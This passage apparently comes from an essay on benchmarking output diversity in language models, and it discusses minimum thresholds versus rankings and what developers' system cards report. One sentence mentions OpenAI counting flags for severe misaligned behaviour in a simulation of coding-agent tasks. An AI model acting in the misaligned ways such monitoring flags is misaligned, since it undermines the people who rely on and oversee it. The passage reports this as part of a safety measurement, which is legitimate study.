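A developer can at least state which distribution it used and report results for several. A minimum standard may also be safer than a ranking. Abhishek and colleagues suggest ruling out models above a chosen level of tail risk instead of ranking those that are nearly equal. A similar minimum for diversity would remove the incentive to add variety that users don't want, but also any incentive to exceed the minimum, and someone would still have to choose the threshold.

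### What developers publish

No leading developer appears to report output diversity in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists tests of safety, alignment and many abilities, including coding, reasoning, mathematics and computer use, but no test of output diversity. The summary of the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers alignment and cybersecurity.

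The closest published measure to a tail-sensitive benchmark counts rare failures. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as another OpenAI model, Sol. A company that can run a simulation of this size can easily generate the 11,000 short answers that NoveltyBench requires.
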